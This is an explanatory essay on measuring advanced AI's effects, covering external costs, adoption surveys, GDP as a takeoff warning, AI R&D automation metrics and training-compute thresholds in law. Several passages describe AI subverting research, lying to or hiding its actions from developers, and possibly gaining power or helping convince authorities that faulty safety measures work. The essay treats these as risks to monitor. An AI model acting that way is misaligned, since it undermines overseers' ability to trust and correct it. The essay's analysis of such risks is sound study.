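# Headline indicators for the effects of advanced AI, and why its external costs have no agreed measure

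## What headline indicators and external costs are

A headline indicator is one of a few regularly published numbers meant to summarise a large subject for decision-makers and the public. The best-known is the unemployment rate, which statistical offices publish every month and which governments, central banks and voters use to judge how hard it is to find work. The concentration of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, in parts per million, serves the same purpose for climate change.

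The unemployment rate is a useful headline indicator because being out of work is bad for most people, so a rise is bad news without further argument. A few more parts per million of carbon dioxide hurt nobody directly, but physics connects the concentration to warming, and climate scientists can put a range on how much warming follows. Advanced AI has plenty of similarly indirect indicators, such as the amount of computing used to build a new model, but no equivalent of climate physics connects them to effects on people. Indicators that directly measure how people are faring are scarcer and become available later.

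### From chips to third parties

AI affects people through a series of steps, each with its own indicators. Companies buy chips, electricity and data to train models with certain capabilities. People and firms then use the models. Output, jobs and public safety change as a result, and some of these changes harm people who had no part in the transaction.

| Link | Example of an indicator | Kind of measure |
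|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Training compute: the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training a model | Artifact-level |
| Capabilities | Time horizon: the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an AI agent completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% | Artifact-level |
| Use | Share of businesses that used AI in the past two weeks | Systemic |
| Effects | Growth in total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that more labour and more capital do not explain | Systemic |
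| Costs to third parties | Yearly health damage, in dollars, from the exhaust of power plants that supply data centres | Systemic |

Artifact-level measures describe AI systems or the hardware behind them, while systemic measures describe what happens in the economy, society or public safety as people build and use AI. Artifact-level measures are easier to get, since a developer can count operations from its own records and an outsider with access to a model can test it. But an estimate can change even when the model hasn't. In January 2026 METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models and publishes time horizons, enlarged its set of test tasks from 170 to 228. Its estimates for existing models changed, mainly because of the new tasks and random noise between runs.

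A measure of one link in the chain from AI adoption to economic effects is weak evidence about the next. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* (2026). About 69% of the firms used AI, yet nine in ten executives reported that it had had no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. Light use may partly explain this. More than two thirds of the executives used AI regularly, but for an average of only an hour and a half a week. They answered in early 2026 about past effects, so the survey may understate how AI is affecting firms now.

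### External costs

An external cost, or negative externality, is a cost that falls on third parties instead of those who cause it, and that the price leaves out. Helbling (2010), in *What Are Externalities?*, an explainer for the International Monetary Fund, uses the traditional example of pollution, in which the polluter weighs its own costs and profits but ignores the neighbour's medical bills. CORE Econ's textbook chapter *Unit 10 Market successes and failures* includes smaller cases, such as students who wake a street at night and commuters who drive instead of taking the train when the low price of fuel leaves out the environmental cost.

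Suppose a firm rents out computing time at $100 a batch and generates its own electricity with gas turbines. Its costs rise as it gets busier because it has to use older, less efficient machines, and the *n*th batch of the day costs it 50 + *n*/2 dollars. The 80th batch therefore has a private cost of $90, and the firm runs it because it makes a $10 profit. But the exhaust from each batch also does $20 of harm to the health of people living nearby, who neither buy computing nor receive compensation. Adding this harm to the private cost gives the 80th batch a social cost of $110. The batch is worth $100 to the customer, so running it leaves society as a whole $10 worse off.

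The firm keeps producing until its own cost for another batch reaches the price, which happens at 100 batches a day. If it had to count the harm to its neighbours, it would stop at 60, where the social cost of another batch reaches $100. The 40 extra batches are the overproduction that Helbling describes, and they waste about $400 a day. In 1920 the economist Arthur Pigou proposed taxing polluters by the amount of harm they do to others. A tax of $20 a batch would cut the firm's output to 60.

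Under the tax, the harm to the neighbours falls from $2,000 a day to $1,200, but not to zero, because the first 60 batches are worth more than everything they cost, harm included. Policy should therefore not necessarily aim to bring an indicator of external costs down to zero. The example also contains two quantities that people might call "the external cost". The total, $2,000 a day before the tax, helps people judge how serious the problem is. A tax authority needs the marginal external cost, which is the $20 of harm that one more batch adds. Converting one into the other is easy here only because every batch does the same damage. In practice, the harm from a unit of electricity or a chatbot conversation depends on where, when and to whom it happens. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, accept that a corrective tax should ideally equal the marginal external cost but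 concede that this cost is often difficult to estimate.

Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that the parties can sometimes solve the problem by bargaining instead of through a tax. For example, the neighbours could pay the firm to run fewer batches. Helbling explains that this requires clear property rights, cheap negotiation and no important gaps in what each side knows. These conditions are hard to meet when the harm is spread thinly over millions of people who may not know that an AI system was involved. Activities can also have external benefits, which make private returns smaller than social ones. Helbling's example is research, since other inventors build on discoveries they did not pay for. AI plainly produces some external benefits, and a measure of external costs alone leaves them out.

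### Losses that come through prices

Many people lose from AI without bearing an external cost in this sense. For example, a translator who used to charge $100 for a document may now get only $60 because clients can use AI instead. The translator loses $40 and the client gains $40, so money has moved between them and nothing has been wasted. Economists call this a pecuniary externality (a price-mediated effect), because the loss comes only through a change in market prices. Standard economics does not count it as a market failure. The exhaust from the gas turbines is different, because a neighbour who develops asthma loses health that no one else gains.

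The translator's loss is still real, and it still matters to a government. It belongs under effects, in the figures for wages and jobs. Adding it to a total of external costs would count a transfer as a destruction of value. The standard view works best where people can insure themselves against price changes, but hardly anyone can insure the market value of their skills. Without such insurance, gains and losses from a price change no longer cancel out exactly in terms of welfare, and the market outcome can be inefficient.

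The distinction is hard to apply in practice, and writers on AI draw it in different places. Faivre and Cen say that replacing labour with AI is not itself an externality, but argue that its wider consequences may be, for instance when governments lose payroll tax just as more people need support. They also treat higher electricity bills for households near data centres as strong evidence of an external cost. By the definition used here, only some of that increase qualifies, and household bills do not show how much. If data centres bid up the price of power, households lose and the sellers of power gain, which is a price-mediated effect. If a utility builds capacity for a data centre that then uses less than expected, and regulators let the utility recover the money from all its customers, households pay for equipment built to meet someone else's plans, which is an external cost.

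### Timing, stand-ins and comparisons

A leading indicator changes before the outcome of interest, and a lagging one changes after it. For example, the share of businesses that expect to use AI can be a leading indicator of how many will use it. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between December 2025 and May 2026, 17% to 20% of American businesses were using AI, and 20% to 23% expected to be using it within six months. By early October the share using it had reached 24.6%, slightly more than businesses had expected, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultancy's analysis of the Bureau's data. Productivity statistics are a lagging indicator, because firms need time to reorganise around a new tool before it affects their output.

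A proxy is something measurable that stands in for something nobody measures directly. It can change even when the thing it stands for does not. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) traced how firms with 250 or more employees answered the Bureau's question about AI use. In September 2025, about 12% said they used AI in producing goods or services. In November the Bureau began asking about use in any business function, and by February 2026 the figure was around 30%. Nobody can say how much of that increase came from growth in AI use rather than the new wording. The figure then rose to about 40% by October with the wording unchanged, which is better evidence of growth. Following an executive order, the Bureau has since changed the question again and now asks businesses about their use of "Super Intelligence".

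A counterfactual is what would have happened without the AI activity whose effect someone wants to measure. If a call centre adopts AI and cuts 50 jobs, while similar centres without AI cut 30, the best estimate of AI's effect is closer to 20 than to 50. No one observes the counterfactual, so every figure for an effect or an external cost depends on an estimate of it.

### The 2019 Stanford workshop

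People who compile AI statistics have worried for years about how to measure AI's effects. The AI Index is a Stanford project that publishes a large yearly collection of data on AI. On 30 October 2019 it brought more than 150 experts together at the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) to discuss how to measure the technology and its impact. Mishra, Clark and Perrault (2020), in *Measurement in AI Policy*, drew six problems from more than 40 talks. Three concerned the field itself: how to define AI, what counts as technical progress, and how to use data on publications. The others were how to measure AI's economic impact, its impact on society, and the risks of systems already in use. The paper's summary of those risks consists of questions, such as which metrics could track deepfakes, surveillance or autonomous weapons.

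Stanford HAI's *How Do Governments Track and Understand AI?* (2020), an interview with the same three makers of the Index, includes a blunt version of the workshop's central question: "Do we have any agreed-upon metrics about benefits and risks?" None of the three answered yes. Raymond Perrault said it was difficult to decide what to count as AI. AI is essential to a self-driving car but makes up a fairly small share of its cost, so it is unclear how much of the investment or benefit a statistician should credit to AI. Jack Clark compared the field to a car industry that had never standardised horsepower, leaving each company free to invent its own unit.

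Clark also warned that a headline number can hide failures. A facial recognition system can have a good overall accuracy score while failing badly on one group of people. At the workshop, the Stanford economist Susan Athey said that researchers need short-term measures that predict long-term outcomes, because they cannot wait ten years to see how something turned out. But improving a short-term measure, she said, can sometimes work directly against the long-term goal. Several participants already used job advertisements asking for AI skills as a proxy for AI adoption, since surveys of firms were slower and cost more. Clark returned to the problem in 2021, when he and Jess Whittlestone proposed that governments monitor AI themselves.

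### AI in late 2026

The systems under discussion in 2019 were far weaker than today's. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic's November announcement of its newest models, reports that in testing before release they solved two open problems in black hole physics, among other results. They also designed three working electronic devices from scratch, and in 30 hours turned the long proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. One version, with safeguards against biological misuse and cyberattacks, is open to any user.

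Use has spread about as fast. According to CTV News, OpenAI announced in July that it had passed one billion active users, less than four years after it launched ChatGPT. Its more recent figure is 1.2 billion users a week, which probably counts some people more than once. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) cites OpenAI's acknowledgement that multiple accounts and devices can lead to double counting.

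The 2026 edition of Stanford HAI's *AI Index* describes a widening gap between what AI can do and how prepared people are to manage it, and adds that the field is becoming less open with its data. Even the share of businesses using AI, which should be one of the easier things to count, differs widely between sources. The Census figure for the United States is about a quarter. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product or service in September, based on an index that the finance company Ramp builds from corporate spending. That is about twice the Census figure, even though the index leaves out free tools and AI features inside other software and so would miss some users whom the Census question would count. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed executives in four countries and got 69%.

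## Deciding what the indicators must warn of

The Census figure for business AI use is about a quarter, while Ramp's is more than half. Which is the better measure depends on its purpose. An investor estimating the market for AI products wants to count the firms that pay, while an official who wants to know how many workplaces AI has reached has to count free tools too. Anyone choosing indicators should therefore start by identifying who will use them, what decision they could change, and how much warning that decision needs.

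If AI systems took over most of the research at one leading AI company while the rest of the economy stayed the same, national output would hardly change, so a central bank would have no reason to react. A labour ministry might notice a few thousand engineers changing jobs. For a body that guards against catastrophic risk, the takeover of research could be the most important event of the decade, because the company might soon build far more powerful systems than anyone has prepared for.

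### A central bank, a labour ministry and a risk body

A central bank wants to know whether AI is raising how much the economy can produce without pushing up inflation. It can revise its interest rate at the next meeting, so it can wait for solid data. Suitable measures include productivity growth and the capital share, the fraction of national income that goes to owners of capital rather than workers. Both appear in *Tracking the economic singularity*, a set of 12 economic indicators that the Stanford Digital Economy Lab updates monthly. The set also includes real interest rates (interest rates after inflation), which may give some advance warning because people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so they want a higher return for lending.

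A labour ministry decides on retraining and unemployment support, and a new programme can take a year or more to set up. The ministry needs to know which workers' job prospects are worsening, since total employment can hold steady while one occupation stops hiring beginners. In June 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) launched a dashboard of jobs and wages with the payroll company ADP, whose chief economist described the data as close to real time. MeriTalk SLG's *Stanford Digital Economy Lab Launches AI Economic Indicators Platform* reports that the dashboard tracks the labour market monthly from anonymised payroll records. Such records show a drop in hiring soon after it happens, but not whether AI caused it.

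A body that guards against catastrophic risk has to act before the harm occurs, and a handful of companies hold much of the information it needs. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose more than a dozen metrics of how far AI is automating AI research and whether people can still supervise it. These include how researchers divide their time, how often companies use AI for high-stakes decisions, and how often AI systems subvert the research process. Their central quantity is the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. No single metric captures the gap, but some combinations would be worrying, for example if companies gave AI more high-stakes decisions while finding more defects in its work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) would add the spread of autonomous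 agents in safety-relevant work and the companies' own test results on cyberattacks and biological weapons.

Even with good figures, the body must still decide when to act. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) says Anthropic reported that its model Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August. "Leading" means that Claude completed most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervised and approved the result. OpenAI publishes similar figures, but neither company has proposed a level at which its figures would trigger limits. Such a level is hard to set. In a survey of 25 AI researchers that the paper cites, one said that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less it has to do with the runaway progress that people fear. Bodkin and colleagues propose an audit that can itself stop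 work. An independent auditor picks a piece of research, and the people responsible must explain it without AI's help. If they can't, work on it stops until they can.

### World output as a warning sign

The best-known argument about what to watch is about world GDP. Researchers use "takeoff" to mean AI's shift from a small influence on the world to an overwhelming one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by duration, from minutes to centuries, but AI Impacts, a research group, points out that it is usually unclear exactly what would count as a takeoff. In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test that uses only output statistics. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

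World output grows by about 3% a year, a rate that doubles it in 23 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, so even Christiano's "slow" takeoff would be faster than anything in modern economic history. The test is appealing partly because it covers every use of AI at once, so nobody has to guess which application will matter most.

Christiano also defended a theory behind it in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a published conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a fellow researcher who disagreed. He argues that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that would already transform the economy and military power almost as much. Developers are trying to make AI useful, so its usefulness should rise fairly steadily. On this view, the most dangerous systems would arrive in a world that AI had already visibly disrupted, and growth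 would be a reasonable indicator of AI's other effects.

But even steady progress can fail the test. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* describes a hypothetical economy in which AI is a perfect substitute for people and AI output triples every year. The figures below assume that human output stays at 100.

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth in total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 | – |
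| 1 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2% |
| 2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7% |
| 3 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

The first one-year doubling starts in year 4. Output rises by 98% over the four years before it, just short of doubling, so this takeoff counts as fast even though AI never made a sudden jump. If AI output grew 2.5-fold a year instead, the economy would easily double over the four years before the first one-year doubling, and the takeoff would count as slow. In the original example, growth would look clearly unusual by year 2 or 3, so GDP could give roughly one or two years' warning of the doubling year, less the months statisticians need to publish the figures. That might be enough for a central bank, but whether it is enough for a risk body depends on when the danger comes.

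### Could the danger come first?

In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues that people could lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI years before economic growth accelerates. AI speeds up growth only after it has gained certain abilities and firms have put them to work, so faster growth is a late effect of AI progress. Kokotajlo compares predicting AI from GDP to predicting fossil fuel use from the trend in global temperature.

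The date that matters for preventing a catastrophe is what he calls the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. This loss may be gradual, and it may come well before any visible disaster. It too would be an effect of AI's abilities, but perhaps of different ones and after a different delay. Anyone who expects the two events to coincide therefore has to show that the abilities are closely related and the delays similar.

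Kokotajlo gives several reasons why the point of no return might come earlier. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run is too expensive to replace most workers, but it could be the power behind a political faction. Raising world output takes years because it requires designing products, building factories and competing with established firms. Conquest can be faster, as when Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. A dangerous AI might not need to conquer anything. If its safety measures were defective, it would only have to help persuade the authorities that they worked, which many respected people would probably already be saying.

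His historical case is European colonialism. By 1700, on his account, European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans, but world output was still on roughly the trend it had followed since antiquity. The Industrial Revolution began around 1760, and growth did not pick up much until about 1850. Someone in 1700 waiting for world GDP to accelerate would have missed the conquest of much of the world.

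The case shows that this order of events is possible, but not that it is likely. Kokotajlo himself calls the analogy far from perfect. The case also points to a weakness of any world total. Because it adds the conquerors and the conquered together, it can stay on trend while whole societies collapse.

Kokotajlo also concedes that his argument is not conclusive, and that the point of no return could come at the same time as faster growth or even years after it. He takes this as support for his main claim that GDP is only loosely connected to what matters, and he is right about that. His expectation that the point of no return will probably come first is much less well supported. He lists ways this could happen but doesn't show how likely they are, and AI has many more ways to be useful than to seize power. He replies that a few useful applications won't noticeably change world output. AI might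 have to automate 30% of human tasks to do that, he argues, and by then it could well have the abilities needed for a takeover. But the 30% is an illustration, and nobody knows the real threshold for faster growth or for the point of no return.

Recent experience supports the first step of the argument. AI now leads about a quarter of the research at one AI company, yet the Stanford Digital Economy Lab sees no decisive evidence of a takeoff in its economic indicators. So AI's abilities have advanced well ahead of economic growth. We can't infer from this how close a point of no return is, or whether there will be one.

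Yudkowsky goes further than Kokotajlo. In his conversation with Christiano, he expects world GDP to stay on trend until the world abruptly ends, because regulation and slow institutions would hold back the economic effects of weaker systems. For example, designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day achieves little if approval still takes most of the time. If he is right, GDP gives no warning. But we should also expect steady growth if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology like the radio, so we cannot use years of normal GDP figures to distinguish between the two views.

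Kokotajlo would rather have a vague definition of the right thing than use GDP, even if GDP is concrete and easy to measure. He suggests asking whether smaller failures will give people a chance to learn, how worried people are, and how widely AI capabilities are spread. None of these has a ready-made measure. He also thinks the market value of leading AI projects would be a significantly better proxy than GDP. That value is available daily, but it also rises and falls with interest rates and investors' moods.

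### The case for evidence from the real world

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, shares much of the concern about rapid AI progress but wants stronger evidence than test scores before anyone raises the alarm. In an October 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin for 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, she called observed productivity, above all inside AI companies, the "ultimate real-world measure". If these companies' researchers are making discoveries faster, she said, that is "a very late but also very clear signal".

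Cotra sees two problems with benchmarks. Models max them out and researchers replace them with harder ones, and a perfect score on the existing tests would not prove that a model was dangerous. She still wants each company to report its highest internal scores on hacking, software engineering and autonomy every three months. Companies usually publish scores when they release a model, so a company could use a much stronger one internally for months without outsiders knowing.

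Cotra is more interested in how much authority companies hand over to AI. She would ask what share of pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase) AI both mostly wrote and mostly reviewed, rather than what share of code AI writes, which is the figure executives like to announce. A high share would mean that people had largely left the process. She would also like companies to survey staff about how much AI speeds them up, to run randomised trials by giving new tools to some teams before others, and to report cases in which a model lied about something important or hid what it had done.

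The trials so far show why one trial is not enough. METR's first trial found that AI slowed experienced software developers down. Mogensen and Stockton report in *Beyond benchmarks* that a newer trial suggests the opposite, but that problems with its method limit confidence in the result. Even a precise definition can be impossible to check directly. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defines full automation of AI research as the point at which the leading company could fire all its technical staff and its progress would slow by less than 25%, but no company is going to fire its staff to find out.

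Companies have commercial reasons to keep such figures private. They could send the figures to a third party that publishes an industry total, but Cotra thinks there are so few companies that people would guess whose numbers were whose. A government agency could instead collect the figures in confidence, as Mogensen and Stockton say a central bank might do with data from financial institutions. Cotra considers this better than nothing but prefers publication, because a small agency may struggle to interpret the data and to convince everyone else. Chan and colleagues favour confidential reporting for some metrics, such as subversion incidents. Confidential reporting can be combined with publication, so that a risk body can act on the confidential details while the public sees enough to judge whether it should act.

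The Stanford Digital Economy Lab is more cautious about early signals. For its tracker, it prefers direct measures of economic impact to "more leading, speculative indicators", because it expects a real transformation of growth to show up in the direct measures eventually. Sceptics have reason to want this kind of proof because, as Cotra acknowledges, electricity, television and computers never produced a visible jump in growth in the richest economies. But GDP can also miss change that has already happened. A comment on Wiblin's post about the interview cites AI-generated pictures and video, which have multiplied enormously but add little to GDP because they cost so little to make.

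More data may not end the argument. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that experts start from different assumptions about how AI research works and may read the same figures differently. If AI writes twice as much code, someone who thinks computing power is the bottleneck will expect little acceleration, while someone who thinks labour is will expect a lot. CSET still considers better indicators valuable. They will be more useful if people state in advance which results would change their minds.

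### Criteria for a good indicator

Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones* says a milestone should be clearly defined, reflect real impact, measure the thing itself instead of a proxy, and rule out trivial solutions. A program called Racter "wrote" a published book in 1984, for instance, but the book was little more than a stunt. The essay also describes a subtler problem with measuring AI by the share of open requests on software projects that it can handle. As AI improves, it clears the easy requests and the hard ones remain, so the share stays near zero however good AI becomes.

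For regularly published indicators, timing and cost matter as well. The following list covers the main requirements.

| Criterion | What a good indicator does | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Changes when the outcome of interest changes | Scores soar while results in real work stay flat |
| Timeliness | Arrives while the user can still act | The user regularly learns the news elsewhere first |
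| Attribution to AI | Separates AI's effect from other causes | It moves just as much where hardly anyone uses AI |
| Coverage | Includes the people, firms and systems that matter | Known cases are missing, such as models in internal use only |
| Resistance to gaming | Stays accurate when money or rules depend on it | It improves after a target is set, but independent checks do not |
| Cost | Is cheap enough to keep up for years | Updates slip, or fewer firms answer the survey each time |

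Few indicators will do well on every row, and users should not weight the rows equally. A central bank that reacts to a false signal can reverse course within months, but it loses credibility if it does so often, so it should put validity ahead of speed. A labour ministry needs attribution more than the others do, because retraining people for work that AI is about to take over would waste their time. A risk body should accept noisier and earlier signals, because a missed warning may be impossible to correct and a false alarm might cause a few months' delay. It should use these signals first to trigger limited responses, such as an outside inspection.

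## Measuring the inputs: training compute and price-performance

Training compute is one of the earliest signals available to a body that guards against catastrophic risk. A company has to arrange the chips for a large model months before anyone can test it, and can estimate in advance how many operations those chips will perform. Outsiders can often make their own estimate from a few published details. Legislators in Europe and the United States have also written training compute into law, so anyone choosing indicators will come across it, whether or not it tracks the effects they care about.

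### Two ways to estimate training compute

A language model is a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training it processes text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. For every token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to predict what comes next. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from a non-profit institute that tracks AI development, explains why this second stage costs twice as much. Each layer of the model needs one calculation to find how its own parameters should change, and another to pass the error back to the layer before. Two operations plus four makes six:

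Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model with 200 billion active parameters and 50 trillion training tokens has an estimated training compute of 6 × (2×10¹¹) × (5×10¹³) = 6×10²⁵ FLOP, or 6 followed by 25 zeros. The calculation counts only active parameters because developers divide many large models into "experts", only a few of which process any given token. If this model had 2 trillion parameters in total, using that number instead would make the estimate ten times too high.

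The other method starts from the hardware:

Training compute ≈ chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the chips' actual speed as a share of their theoretical peak. In large training runs it is usually 30% to 50%, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Suppose the developer of the same model used 20,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, for 87 days at 40% utilisation. The total is also about 6×10²⁵ operations. An analyst who knew everything except the utilisation could assume 30% to 50% and get a range of 4.5×10²⁵ to 7.5×10²⁵, which is close enough for most purposes.

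Other gaps in what developers report can cause larger errors. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which documents how the institute fills in its database of models, gives the example of MedBERT, a small medical model. Its developers reported training it for one week on one chip but left out the number format, which alone could change the compute estimate fourfold. For many leading models, outsiders know neither the chips used nor the number of parameters. Epoch then estimates compute from benchmark scores. It fits a curve to the scores of models whose compute is known and reads off the compute that would normally produce the new model's scores. Because these estimates depend on an assumed relationship between compute and scores, they can't be used to study that relationship, and Epoch tells researchers to exclude them from such studies.

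Epoch grades its estimates by their margin of error at 90% confidence. A "Confident" estimate should be within a factor of 3 of the truth, a "Likely" one within a factor of 10 and a "Speculative" one within a factor of about 31. Epoch's figure for GPT-4 is speculative because it relies on second-hand reports of the hardware and training time. With the same uncertainty, the model in the example could have used anything from 2×10²⁴ to nearly 2×10²⁷ operations.

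### What the growth rates imply

Analysts quote growth either as a yearly multiple or as a doubling time. A quantity that grows *g*-fold each year doubles every ln 2 / ln *g* years, so one that grows fivefold doubles about every 0.43 years, or 5.2 months. The table applies this formula to figures from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated on 5 November 2026.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time by the formula | Doubling time on the dashboard |
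|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models, since 2020 | 5× | 5.2 months | 5.2 months |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× | 9.1 months | 9 months |
| AI chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49× | 1.74 years | 1.7 years |

The figures are consistent, but the first is imprecise. Epoch AI gives a 90% range of fourfold to sixfold for annual growth in training compute, so the doubling time could be from 4.6 to 6 months.

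The dashboard also puts growth in the cost of training at 3.5× a year. Multiplied by the 1.49× improvement in chips, that gives 5.2×, close to the observed growth in compute. The periods do not match exactly, so this is only a rough check, but it suggests that higher spending accounts for about three quarters of the growth. Training compute therefore largely measures how much companies are willing to spend on a single model. It could level off because investors lost patience, even if research was going well.

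Training compute has also grown faster than the supply of chips. If both rates continued, the share of new computing capacity that the largest training run needs would double every year. If that share is 1% today, it would exceed 100% within seven years. The fivefold trend must therefore slow at some point, but a slowdown would not by itself mean that AI had stopped improving.

### Three meanings of price-performance

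Price-performance is how much a dollar buys, but people use the term for operations per dollar, the price per token and the price of a fixed level of capability. These measures improve at very different rates.

Epoch's dashboard shows hardware price-performance, measured in operations per dollar, improving by 49% a year on average, but the improvement was uneven. Price-performance hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Anyone who measured it over a single year could have concluded that progress had stopped or that it was very fast, depending on the year.

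*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) finds that the list price per token fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026. It halved every 1.10 years among the cheapest models and every 1.55 years among mid-priced ones. But halving every 1.10 years for six years produces only a 44-fold fall, so the 600-fold figure probably compares different kinds of model at the start and the end. The price per token also doesn't reflect how many tokens a task takes. For example, a task that takes 10,000 tokens at $10 per million costs 10 cents. If a newer model charges $2 per million but needs 100,000 tokens, the same task costs 20 cents, so the price per token has fallen by 80% while the price of the task has doubled.

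The price of a fixed level of capability avoids part of this problem. Epoch AI took a well-known model's score on a benchmark and found the cheapest model at each date that matched it. Matching GPT-3.5 on a test of general knowledge cost $20 per million tokens in November 2022 and 7 cents by October 2024. Across six benchmarks and a range of scores, prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, with a median of 50. For GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions, the factor was 40 per year. The fastest falls all began after January 2024 and the data end in early 2025, so those rates may not have lasted. Epoch also left out reasoning models, which generate many tokens of working before they answer, because a price per token understates their cost.

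Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured the price of running a whole test rather than the price per token, which let them include reasoning models. They estimate a much slower fall in price for the best-value models, 5- to 10-fold a year. They attribute about a threefold yearly improvement to better algorithms, after adjusting for cheaper hardware and counting only models that anyone can run, whose prices competition should keep near cost. The rate again depended heavily on performance, with prices on the science questions falling 31-fold a year for the highest-scoring group of models and only 1.7-fold for the lowest. The software engineering data were too sparse to rule out no improvement.

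The lower estimate is the better guide to what users pay, because it counts the tokens they need. Even so, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running a benchmark on whatever models were current had stayed flat or risen, since newer models are larger and reason for longer. A firm that always buys the best model could therefore face rising bills even as the price of last year's capability falls sharply. For a central bank or a labour ministry, the price of a fixed task is still the most useful of the three measures, since an employer can compare it with a wage. But it has to be the price of a specific task done to a specific standard, because an average across all tasks would hide most of the variation.

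### Nordhaus and the price of a computation

Well before language models existed, the economist William Nordhaus applied this approach to computers in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007). He aimed to price a standard bundle of computations, regardless of who or what performed them. The series covers 253 devices, from clerks working by hand in 1850 to the personal computers of 2006. One unit of computing power is roughly the speed of a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies two in 80 seconds. Since early machines could only add and later ones could simulate the weather, Nordhaus had to link several measures, each suited to its period.

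The cost of computing fell by a factor of about seven trillion. Almost all of that progress came after 1945, when price-performance improved by an average of 45% a year. Nordhaus uses logarithmic rates, so this equals ordinary annual growth of about 57%, slightly faster than the 49% that Epoch reports for AI chips. AI hardware is thus getting cheaper at roughly the pace that computing as a whole kept up for six decades, and the unusual part of the recent growth in training compute is the increase in spending.

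The price of computing falls much faster when it is measured by the task instead of the machine. From about 1970 to 2004, the US government's price index for computers fell by around 20% a year, against about 50% for Nordhaus's series. Government statisticians based their index on the prices of components, while Nordhaus measured what the machines could do. The gap also reflects the fact that computers had become more than calculators. In 2005 the processor accounted for only $218 of the price of an $809 Dell computer, and the rest went on parts such as disk drives and ports, which were not getting cheaper as quickly.

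Nordhaus warned that this enormous fall in cost did not bring an equally large gain in welfare. As computing gets cheaper, people use it for less valuable things. Its contribution to the economy also depends on how much of the economy's capital consists of computers. Computers, software and office equipment made up 0.1% of the US capital stock in 1945 and 2.3% in 2000, so the same rate of improvement contributed far more in 2000 than in 1945. Similarly, a 50-fold fall in the price of answering science questions with AI has little effect on output if few people were paying for answers before.

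### Why the law counts operations

Legislators want to identify models that could do serious harm, but the harm depends on what people later do with a model, and no one can test a model for dangerous abilities until it exists. More compute has generally produced more capable models, so legislators use compute as a proxy for capability, and capability as a proxy for effects.

In the European Union, general-purpose models with "systemic risk" face stricter duties. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* gives the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, after that summer's amendments. A model falls into the systemic-risk class if it has "high impact capabilities", and the law presumes that it does if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a threshold the amendments did not change. A developer can present evidence that its model is less capable than its training compute suggests, as Technology's Legal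 Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and according to the AI Act Service Desk, the model's autonomy or ability to use tools can determine that decision.

California's threshold is ten times higher. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the enacted law, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's successful attempts at problems. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that a Biden-era executive order, since rescinded, used the same number. The heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have combined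 the 10²⁶ threshold with a training-cost threshold of $100 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. As of October 2026, New York also used 10²⁶, according to Rijo (2026) in *Explaining frontier model*.

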